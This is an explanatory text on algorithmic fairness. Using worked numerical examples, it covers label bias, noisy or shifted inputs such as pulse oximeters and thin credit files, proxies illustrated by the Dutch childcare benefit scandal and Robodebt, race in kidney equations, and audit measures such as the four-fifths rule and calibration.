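| NIH (disease on chest X-ray), women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin tumour), dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing 80% of the group hardly changed the gap in any of the eight cases. Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in two cases, women in Adult and the chest X-rays, and significantly narrowed it for unmarried people. Relabelling had much larger effects. Changing a fifth of the positive labels significantly widened the gap in four cases, and on Adult the gap between men and women grew from 0.08 to 0.21.

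Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasises scarcity in training data and that label bias matters more. The table generally supports this, although removing all the women from Adult's training data also raised the gap to 0.21. Removing 80% of them made little difference, probably because Adult is large enough that well over a thousand remained. A group that makes up a small share of a dataset can still be large enough for a simple model to learn from.

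The damage from relabelling also depended on proxies, because the models did not have the protected attribute as an input. To measure the proxies' strength, the researchers trained a second model to guess each person's group from the same inputs. They scored it by how often it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.93 in the four cases with the largest gaps after full relabelling (both Adult cases, Crime and the chest X-rays) and below 0.70 for COMPAS and Folktables.

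When the proxies were weak, the false labels affected predictions for both groups. On COMPAS and Folktables, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too, so the gap grew little or not at all, even though the bad labels had made the model worse for everyone. As the researchers removed the most revealing inputs from Adult one by one, relabelling widened the gap less and less. The paper also proposes measures for detecting scarcity, label bias and proxies in a dataset.

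One of its bolder suggestions is that it may be fairer to leave a group out of training if a fifth of the group's positive labels are wrong. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight cases, but in most of them the difference was smaller than its own standard deviation. Only the result for unmarried people stands out clearly.

The experiments have other limits. Most of the datasets are tables, some small, and the main results for these come from logistic regression, a simple model that needs few examples. Scarcity may matter more for a large neural network that must learn to tell faces apart. The two image datasets only partly test this, because they concern diagnosis rather than identity, and women made up 46% of the X-ray data before any images were removed.

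The researchers also chose which labels to change, and always changed them against the same group. Real label bias may be rarer, or concentrated among certain people, as with the clerks at particular branches in the loan example. Relabelling a fifth of a group's successes is not obviously comparable to removing a fifth of its members, so the experiments cannot show which problem does more harm in practice. The unaltered data are not necessarily correct either, since the COMPAS data, for instance, still rely on re-arrest.

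Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups for testing rather than training. It is hard to test a model reliably on a small group, whatever the group's share of the training data. If a test includes 20 ill patients from group B and the model flags 16 of them, its measured true positive rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

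## Inputs that are less accurate for some people

Even with correct labels and plenty of records from every group, a model can work badly for one group if its inputs describe that group's members less accurately. For example, a medical sensor may be less accurate on dark skin. The errors can be a *systematic shift*, which makes a group's readings too high or too low on average, or *random noise*, which makes each person's reading less reliable but leaves the average correct.

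### A shift across a threshold

Suppose a lender scores each applicant and accepts anyone with 60 points or more. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, ten at every true score from 55 to 64, so 50 people in each group should get a loan. But most people in group B rent their homes, and because the credit files omit rent paid on time, everyone in the group loses two points. They need a true score of 62 to get a loan, so the lender accepts 30 of them instead of 50.

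An error of two points reduces the group's loans by 40% because so many applicants are close to the threshold. If there were one applicant at each score from 0 to 99, the group would lose only two loans out of 40 from the same error. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves more generally that an institution that systematically underestimates a group's scores will select too few of its members.

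The lender could discover this error more easily than an error in the labels. Its repayment records are correct, so they would show that borrowers from group B repay more often than borrowers from group A with the same score. The lender could then add two points to the score of everyone in group B, but that would use group membership as an input, as older equations for kidney function did with race. American law forbids this in credit scoring, but the lender could add rent payments to the files instead.

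### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries, as a percentage of the maximum. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and compares how much of each the blood absorbs to estimate the oxygen level. In an experiment on pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that skin pigment makes the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. Doctors use the readings to decide who needs oxygen or a hospital bed, so a reading that is too high can delay treatment.

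In 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings at the University of Michigan Hospital with arterial blood tests made within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed between 92% and 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). In intensive care records from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for white patients. The researchers had each patient's race but no measurement of skin colour.

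In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to covid patients for use at home. They measured skin tone with an instrument and compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with blood tests. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

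This small shift had a large effect at the home scheme's threshold for seeking medical help, a reading of 94% or lower. When patients' true level was 92% or lower, the devices still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the model. False alarms, however, were less common for dark skin. The patients studied were critically ill and the devices were cheap, so the exact rates may not apply to people at home or to hospital equipment.

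The direction of the error also depends on the true oxygen level. All five devices read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so at high levels the extra points could make readings for dark skin more accurate. This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict the others. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) describes a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco in which the median reading was 1.7 points too low. After adjustment for other differences, readings were still about half a point higher for dark skin than for light skin. A fifth of readings were too high, which can hide a lack of oxygen, and these were more likely to come from patients with dark skin.

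Shift and noise can also occur together. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that pulse oximeter readings in American veterans' hospitals were more biased and less precise for Black patients. A normal reading was therefore a less reliable sign that their oxygen would still be adequate at the next test.

The evidence on patient outcomes is weaker. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that dangerously low oxygen despite a normal reading is probably more common in Black than in white patients. Patients with this condition also tend to have worse outcomes. But the studies were too few and too different to establish how much the faulty readings contribute to racial differences in outcomes.

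### The regulator's position

Since 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended, but not required, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. According to Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters for skin tone bias*, only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour.

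In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance to replace its 2013 version (FDA, *Pulse Oximeters*). The draft recommends testing devices on at least 150 people and measuring skin tone both by eye and by instrument. It also limits how much a device's average error may vary with skin tone. Martin and colleagues consider this limit too loose because it would allow a difference of 1.5 points, about the largest they found. They also criticise the main existing measure of accuracy, which combines shift and noise in a single figure. In their data, noise made up most of that figure, so the figure barely reflected the differences that caused so many missed cases.

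The draft could still be hard for many devices to pass. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports tests of 34 oximeters on healthy adults. Eleven of the devices read higher for dark skin than for light skin. Only one device passed the criteria that the researchers expected from the FDA, while 21 passed those they expected from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). For 18 devices, the result could change depending on which participants were chosen, which suggests that the groups of 24 used in the main comparison were too small.

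The FDA had still not finalised its guidance by October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance was on the agency's second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year, to be published if resources permit. Some manufacturers have not waited for it. In June 2026, Medtronic announced that the FDA had cleared a new oximeter that the company had tested across the full range of skin tones. ISO had published its revised standard shortly before.

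### Noise and the pull towards the average

Noise can harm a group even if the errors cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan. The lender sees only whether an applicant's credit file is clean or contains a black mark. The file correctly indicates whether they would repay for 90% of people in group A but only 70% of people in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
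|---|---|---|
| Would repay, clean file | 54 | 42 |
| Would repay, marked file | 6 | 18 |
| Would default, clean file | 4 | 12 |
| Would default, marked file | 36 | 28 |

In group A, 93% of people with clean files and 14% of those with marked files would repay. In group B the figures are 78% and 39%, both closer to the average repayment rate of 60%. A lender should adjust its estimate less when the file is less reliable.

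If the lender knows each applicant's group and breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay, as in the first loan example, it will lend to everyone in group A with a clean file and to nobody in group B. It will refuse all 60 good borrowers in group B, although the two groups are equally likely to repay and the lender holds no prejudice. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*.

A lender that ignored group membership would find that 86% of applicants with clean files repay, and would lend to all of them. The groups would get almost the same number of loans, 58 for group A and 54 for group B. But the lender would refuse 18 good borrowers in group B and only six in group A, and 22% of its loans to group B would default, compared with 7% of its loans to group A.

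*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that ignoring group membership may be misguided when one group's data are noisier. In this example, however, using group membership would leave group B with no loans, because group B needs better evidence and knowing the group does not make its files more informative.

Noise sometimes helps the group with less accurate data. If the lender needed only 35% of borrowers to repay, it would accept everyone in group B but still refuse people in group A with marked files. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites a more general result that a decision-maker who allows for noise selects too few people from the noisier group when fewer than half of all candidates can succeed.

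### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem in American mortgage lending. Their model of a lender uses a formula for the pull towards the average. With a single score *s*, the lender's best estimate of an applicant's quality is

(*h* × *s* + *h*₀ × *μ*) / (*h* + *h*₀).

Here *μ* is the average quality in the applicant's group, *h* is the precision of the score (one divided by the variance of its noise) and *h*₀ is one divided by the variance of quality within the group. Suppose the average is 50 and an applicant scores 70. If *h* is four times *h*₀, the estimate is 66. If the score is noisier and *h* equals *h*₀, the estimate is 60, and the applicant is refused if the cutoff is 65.

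To find out how noisy real scores are, the researchers used credit reports from 2009 to 2017, drawn from a panel of 50 million people. They inferred from names and addresses whether applicants belonged to an ethnic or racial minority. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether they fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. This is only a substitute for mortgage default, but the two were closely related among approved applicants.

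VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score, was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes. Accuracy here means how often the score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the gap came from a formula fitted to the majority or from too few minority borrowers in the training data. They built their own models using data on 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 items from their credit reports. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight in training changed the gap much. They conclude that the model's contribution to the gap is negligible.

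Differences in applicants' credit files explained much more of the accuracy gap. Accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before. The researchers sorted applicants into nine types of file, based on the file's thickness, past defaults and whether it included a mortgage. Differences in how common these types were in each group accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and up to 53% across the two comparisons.

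The rest of the gap, which was concentrated among people with no past default, is harder to explain. Lenders may report first defaults unevenly, or minority and poorer borrowers may be more exposed to income shocks that no credit file could predict. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, did not narrow this gap.

Blattner and Nelson then simulated what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of that gain came from lenders refusing fewer people who deserved a loan. For low-income applicants, the approval gap narrowed by only 0.8 points, so the paper's headline figure of about half does not apply equally to both groups. The simulation also assumes a competitive market in which lenders know how noisy each group's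 scores are.

Thin credit files can stay thin, because someone who is refused a loan can't use it to build the record that would support the next application. The researchers therefore doubt that better scoring formulas will be enough and recommend giving people more ways to generate credit data.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Accurate records can also become a bad input if someone uses them to work out something they don't show. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records showed only annual income. The scheme spread that income evenly over the fortnights and, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains, based debts on the difference between the average and what people had reported while on benefits.

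For example, a casual worker might pick fruit for 13 fortnights of the year, earning $2,000 in each, and have no work for the other 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly reports that she earns nothing. Under a simplified benefit rule, she gets $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200.

- Her yearly income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, and the average over 26 fortnights is $1,000.
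- At $1,000 a fortnight, her benefit would fall by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $400, leaving $200.
- She received $600 in each of 13 fortnights, so the calculation shows a debt of 13 × $400 = $5,200.

She actually owes nothing. Someone who earned exactly $1,000 every fortnight would have the same yearly income, and the average would be correct for that person. Their tax records would show the same income, so the record could at most be a reason to ask for payslips. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the inquiry into the scheme, notes that the method was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year does not match Australia's tax year.

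The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that income averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme continued even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

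The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Many had not paid when the robodebt scheme stopped. In May 2020, the government announced it would refund about A$721 million.

Robodebt's false debts fell on people with irregular incomes, which does not by itself prove discrimination on a protected attribute such as age. Casual workers and students may be younger than other claimants, but an investigator would have to compare how often the scheme produced false debts at different ages to show that it put young people at a particular disadvantage.

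## Inputs that stand in for group membership

An input can be accurate for everyone and still reveal each person's group, as surnames did at St George's. Computer scientists use the term *redundant encoding* when other inputs carry the same information as the protected attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* lists such proxies as one of five routes to unintended discrimination, a classification it takes from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst.

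Inputs that each reveal little about a person's group can reveal much more in combination. Suppose two groups are equally large and a file contains five unrelated clues to a person's group, each right for 70% of people. A majority vote of the five clues is right for 84% of people, and a vote of nine such clues is right for 90%. Real clues overlap, so more are needed to reach the same accuracy, but some files contain hundreds. Deleting only the most obvious proxy may therefore change very little.

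### How a proxy brings a bias back

A hypothetical welfare office has records of 400 old claims, 200 from group A and 200 from group B. In each group, half the claimants sent in a complete form and half an incomplete one. In both groups, 10% of claims with a complete form and 40% of those with an incomplete form contain mistakes. But past officials were harsher on group B and marked another 20 in every 100 of its claims as wrong, whether or not the form was complete. The officials therefore labeled 30% of group B's claims with a complete form as wrong, and 60% of those with an incomplete form.

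The office deletes group membership and trains a model on two inputs, the state of the form and the claimant's district. Nine in ten claimants in North belong to group B, and nine in ten in South belong to group A, whatever the state of their forms. For a complete form from North, the model's best prediction of the label is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%.

| Form | District | Claims actually wrong | Model's score |
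|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | South | 10% | 12% |
| Complete | North | 10% | 28% |
| Incomplete | South | 40% | 42% |
| Incomplete | North | 40% | 58% |

Living in North adds 16 points to the score, although the district has no connection with mistakes. The 16 points are the officials' bias of 20 points multiplied by the difference in group B's share between the districts (0.9 − 0.1). If those shares were 60% and 40%, the district would add four points. Deleting group membership from the file moved most of the bias to the district. If the office had kept it, the model would have added all 20 points for membership in group B and none for the district.

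Now suppose the office can investigate 100 people. The model picks everyone in North with an incomplete form, 90 from group B and ten from group A. A model that used only the form would give all 200 incomplete forms the same score, and a random draw from them would pick about 50 people from each group. Investigators would find about 40 wrong claims either way. Judged by the old labels, however, the first model finds 58 wrong claims and the second only 50, so an ordinary accuracy test would again favour the biased model. (Ceccon and colleagues saw the same dependence in real datasets, where false labels did most damage to a group that the other inputs revealed.)

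Deleting every input linked to the group is rarely a solution. For example, incomplete forms might be more common among people who read the official language badly. Whether a form is complete would then be a proxy too, but it might also be the only useful information that the office handling the forms has.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefit model

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. The benefits division of the tax administration pays the money in advance and reclaims any excess later. The division wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, in a scandal that became public in 2018.

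The most detailed account of the division's risk model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) completed in July 2020. The division had used the model since 2013 to find applications that might contain mistakes. It trained the model on past applications that it considered correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application with these on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see what had raised the scores.

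One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. The director of the division said that being foreign raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. The finance minister later explained that the division had included nationality because of what its earlier checks had found. If those checks had concentrated on foreigners, they would have found more mistakes among foreigners even if Dutch nationals made mistakes just as often.

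A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for that. The authority concluded that using nationality was unlawful because the division could have used a less intrusive method, and discriminatory because nothing objectively justified it. Documents prove that the division used nationality as an indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration says it began in 2013. In 2017 the administration told the authority that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks, but two years later the director admitted that this was incorrect.

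The division dropped the indicator because nationality no longer improved the model's predictions when staff retrained it in 2018, not because the indicator was discriminatory. The tax administration attributes this change to better public information and a better application form, which had reduced mistakes. Redundant encoding would have had the same effect, because nationality adds nothing to a model whose other indicators already reveal it. An input's loss of predictive value therefore does not prove that the model has stopped treating the groups differently.

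### What turned a check into a disaster

By itself, a high score led to a review, a delayed payment and usually a request for documents. The rules on repayment did far more damage. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a missing signature, or a late payment of the parents' own share of the costs, was enough for the division to reclaim everything it had paid, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Families on low incomes owed the most because they had received the most. When parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the division assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. Families lost their homes, and some broke up.

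Officials also selected people by nationality without using the model. After a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants, according to Amnesty. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. The division also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim benefits whether or not the accusation was true.

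The model was probably not the main cause of the harm, though its share is uncertain. One employee told the data protection authority that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. At that rate, the model would have selected about 3,100 applications in the 31 months for which documents prove it used nationality, far fewer than the number of parents harmed. The true figure may be higher, because the division also said that it reviewed nearly every application scoring above 0.8. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

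The official inquiries reached different findings because they examined different subjects. The parliamentary inquiry of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), examined the whole system. It found that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed lawmakers and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month.

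The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined only the use of nationality. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three violations: using nationality in the model, using it in investigations of organised fraud, and storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them. The minister had accepted these findings in September 2020.

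Amnesty went further and called the model racial profiling, because nationality is closely tied to ethnicity. The government replied in August 2021 that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. That reply is hard to reconcile with the minister's earlier admission, and Amnesty is right that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship sorts people by nationality.

### Redress in 2026

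The government told the Dutch parliament, in a letter to the Staten-Generaal, that by the end of 2025 it had assessed everyone who had registered as a victim, more than 69,000 people. Those it recognised received at least €30,000. In answers to the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), it put the average payment at about €40,400 and the total at more than €1.7 billion. About 60% of recognised parents had received exactly the minimum.

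Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to this compensation by the end of 2027. But in September, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling many of the claims was settling about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675. The same month, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that a promised review of all cases in which the authorities had taken victims' children into care would not go ahead for now.

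The children themselves may now have a stronger claim. In a judgment published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), questioned the government about the judgment in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### The case for including sex

Banning every use of group membership, as the Dutch case might suggest, can also produce misleading evidence. Women reoffend less often than men of the same age with a similar criminal record. A risk score that ignores sex averages the two groups' rates, so it overstates the risk for women and understates it for men.

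*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, reports that COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, overstated women's risk of reoffending relative to men's. Among defendants who scored seven out of ten, more than 60% of men were rearrested, compared with fewer than 50% of women. Women with a score of seven were rearrested about as often as men with a score of five. A judge who detained everyone with a seven would therefore unknowingly hold women to a stricter standard.

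Wisconsin used a version of COMPAS that took sex into account. In 2016, the state's Supreme Court rejected a male defendant's challenge to it, reasoning that including sex made the scores more accurate. The remaining objection is that, in principle, a man should not get a higher score because of what other men have done. That objection also applies to age and every other input that a person cannot change.

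### The race coefficient in kidney equations

Using group membership openly in a formula can cause problems, as it did in kidney medicine. Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In the research behind the equations for this estimate, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The standard American equation of 2009 therefore raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%.

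In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below (in millilitres of blood filtered per minute, adjusted for body size). A white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same creatinine level, might both have an estimate of 18 before the race coefficient is applied. The white patient would start to build up waiting time, but the Black patient would not, because the coefficient raises the Black patient's estimate to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9.

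If the coefficient had been right, this difference would have reflected a real difference in kidney function. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) tested the coefficient against direct measurements. The table shows the median error in the same unit.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
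| 2009, coefficient simply deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The old equation made Black patients look healthier than they were, and near the threshold an error of almost four points can delay a transplant by years. But deleting the coefficient produced a larger error in the opposite direction. In September 2021, a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended the refitted equation. Its errors still differ between the groups, making Black patients look sicker than they are and other patients healthier. This reverses the old disadvantage in access to transplants, but it could also mean that some Black patients get too little of the drugs that doctors give in lower doses to people with weak kidneys.

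A second blood marker, cystatin C, offers a better solution. Equations that combined it with creatinine and left out race were more accurate than the new creatinine equation, with smaller differences between the groups. The task force recommended using cystatin C more widely.

The organisation that runs the American transplant list banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to find Black patients on the list whose waiting time had started late because of the old equation, and to backdate the start. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing.

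### When an extra input makes decisions worse

Researchers could tell whether each equation overestimated or underestimated kidney function because they had accurate measurements for study participants. Courts have no comparably accurate record of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use policing to show how an extra input can do harm when such a record is missing.

Suppose two districts each have 100 frequent and 100 occasional offenders. The police patrol one district heavily and the other lightly. The following year, everyone behaves the same way and has the same chance of arrest.

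| | Heavy policing | Light policing |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders arrested | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Occasional offenders arrested | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Frequent offenders among those arrested | 67% | 80% |
| Arrested again the next year | 50% | 17% |

It takes less crime to get arrested in the heavily policed district, so the people arrested there are less likely to be frequent offenders. But they are three times as likely as people arrested elsewhere to be arrested again. A model that predicts re-arrest and includes the district would score them at 50% and the others at 17%. This would mislead a judge who wants to know about crime, because the group less likely to offend frequently gets the higher score. Without the district, everyone arrested would get 43%, which does not separate frequent offenders from the rest but does not rank them in the wrong order.

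Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the recorded one, *X* the inputs that the model keeps and *Z* the input in doubt. Leaving out *Z* makes the prediction of *Y* at least as accurate, measured by average squared error, if

Cov(E[*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*], *Y* | *X*) ≤ 0.

In words, the condition is that among people who are alike on the other inputs, those who get higher scores because of *Z* do not have the true outcome more often. The rule about opposite relationships, described earlier for medical costs, is a special case. The district input in the welfare office example meets the condition because it has no relationship with actual mistakes, so dropping it makes the scores more accurate as well as fairer.

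The condition does not hold if the labels contain only random errors unrelated to the inputs. In that case, the conventional advice to use more inputs is generally right.

To test how much depends on assumptions about *Y*, the researchers trained two models to predict re-arrest, using 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The researchers then simulated actual offending under different assumptions. The smaller model was better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and the larger model was better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Which assumption is true cannot be determined from the arrest records alone.

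The same reasoning applies to sex. If the police arrest women less readily than men for the same offence, re-arrest exaggerates the difference in how often they reoffend, and a score that includes sex will be too lenient towards women. But this alone would not meet the condition for leaving sex out, which requires women to commit new offences at least as often as men with the same record.

### Removing, keeping or adding an input

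An organisation should remove an input linked to a group when the labels are biased against that group and the input has little to do with the true outcome. Removal works only if the remaining inputs do not also indicate group membership, so the organisation has to compare the scores of similar people in each group before and after removing the input. An input that helps predict the true outcome, such as an incomplete form, is usually worth keeping even if it is more common in one group, unless biased labels have distorted the weight the model gives it.

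Adding group membership as an input can help when the same record means different things in different groups and the labels are accurate enough to show the difference. This is the argument for including sex in reoffending scores, although the law may forbid it. As the kidney equations show, the size of the adjustment still needs to be checked against the true outcome, and a better measurement may make the adjustment unnecessary. The Dutch benefits division could likewise have checked whether foreign applicants were living in the country lawfully, without treating their nationality as a sign of risk.

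## Measuring unequal decisions and errors

An auditor can look for unequal results without knowing which fault caused them, or even how the system works. The auditor needs records showing whom the system picked, which group each person belongs to and, for most tests, what later happened to them. Each test compares something different, so a system can pass one and fail another.

A hypothetical warehouse company is trying out software that recommends job applicants. The software gives each applicant either a 70% or a 20% chance of doing the job well, and recommends everyone with 70%. During the trial, the company ignores the recommendations and hires all 2,000 applicants for a month, so it can see how well each of them does the job.

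| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, did well | 336 | 210 |
| Recommended, did badly | 144 | 90 |
| Not recommended, did well | 104 | 140 |
| Not recommended, did badly | 416 | 560 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The software recommended 48% of group A and 30% of group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the *impact ratio*, 0.30 / 0.48 = 0.625. Under the *four-fifths rule*, which American employment regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination.

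The ratio doesn't depend on how well people did. In the trial, 44% of group A and 35% of group B did well, so software that recommended exactly those people would have a ratio of 0.795 and would also narrowly fail. The ratio can also obscure a gap in rejection rates when nearly everyone passes. If 98% of one group and 96% of another passed a screening, the ratio would be 0.98, but the second group's rejection rate would be double the first's.

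### Error rates and calibration

The other common measures compare the recommendations with the actual outcomes. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here the share of recommended applicants who did well.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Recommended and did well / all who did well | 76% | 60% |
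| False positive rate (FPR) | Recommended and did badly / all who did badly | 26% | 14% |
| PPV | Recommended and did well / all recommended | 70% | 70% |

A good worker in group B had a 60% chance of being recommended, compared with 76% for a good worker in group A. Group A also got more false positives, which are an advantage here because they get unsuitable people jobs. Yet a recommended person was equally likely to be a good worker in either group.

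So did a low score. The software is therefore calibrated by group. In symbols, for every score *s*

P(outcome | score *s*, group A) = P(outcome | score *s*, group B).

Calibration concerns the scores, and *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that it does not depend on any later decision. Equal PPV, known as *predictive parity*, concerns everyone above a threshold. When there are more than two scores, they can be calibrated for both groups even though the PPVs differ. Suppose a lender's system flags people who score 60% or 90%. If half of the flagged people in one group and a third of those in the other score 90%, the PPVs are 75% and 70%, although each score is equally reliable for both groups.

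Calibration is a fairly easy test to pass. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that models often meet it by default when their inputs reveal group membership. A developer can also make a score look calibrated by ignoring information, which the paper likens to *redlining*, the past practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. Suppose half the people in a district have a 10% risk of default and half have a 50% risk. If a lender scored them all at 30%, the scores would be calibrated, but a lender that refused loans above 20% risk would turn away the whole district, including the half whose risk is only 10%.

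### Chance, small groups and combinations

The standard error of the difference between two rates, *r*_A and *r*_B, in groups of *n*_A and *n*_B people is

√( *r*_A(1 − *r*_A)/*n*_A + *r*_B(1 − *r*_B)/*n*_B ).

The 95% margin of error is about two standard errors either way. For the warehouse, the gap is 18 points, give or take four. A small firm that recommended 12 of 25 applicants from group A and 6 of 20 from group B would have the same rates as the warehouse and the same ratio of 0.625. But its margin of error would be 28 points, so the true gap could be zero or even favour group B. Two more recommendations in group B would raise the ratio to 0.83.

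In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49% is significant, though their ratio is 0.98. An auditor therefore needs to report the size of a gap as well as its margin of error. Estimating error rates takes more data than estimating selection rates because each error rate is calculated from only some of the people. At the small firm, the true positive rate for group B might be calculated from only seven good workers.

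Averages over a whole group can also conceal who is losing out. Suppose half the warehouse's applicants in each group were women, and the software recommended these shares:

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54% | 42% | 48% |
| Group B | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Both groups | 37% | 41% | 39% |

Women in group B were recommended at little more than a third of the rate for women in group A. A comparison by sex alone does not show this gap, and its ratio of 0.90 gives no cause for concern.

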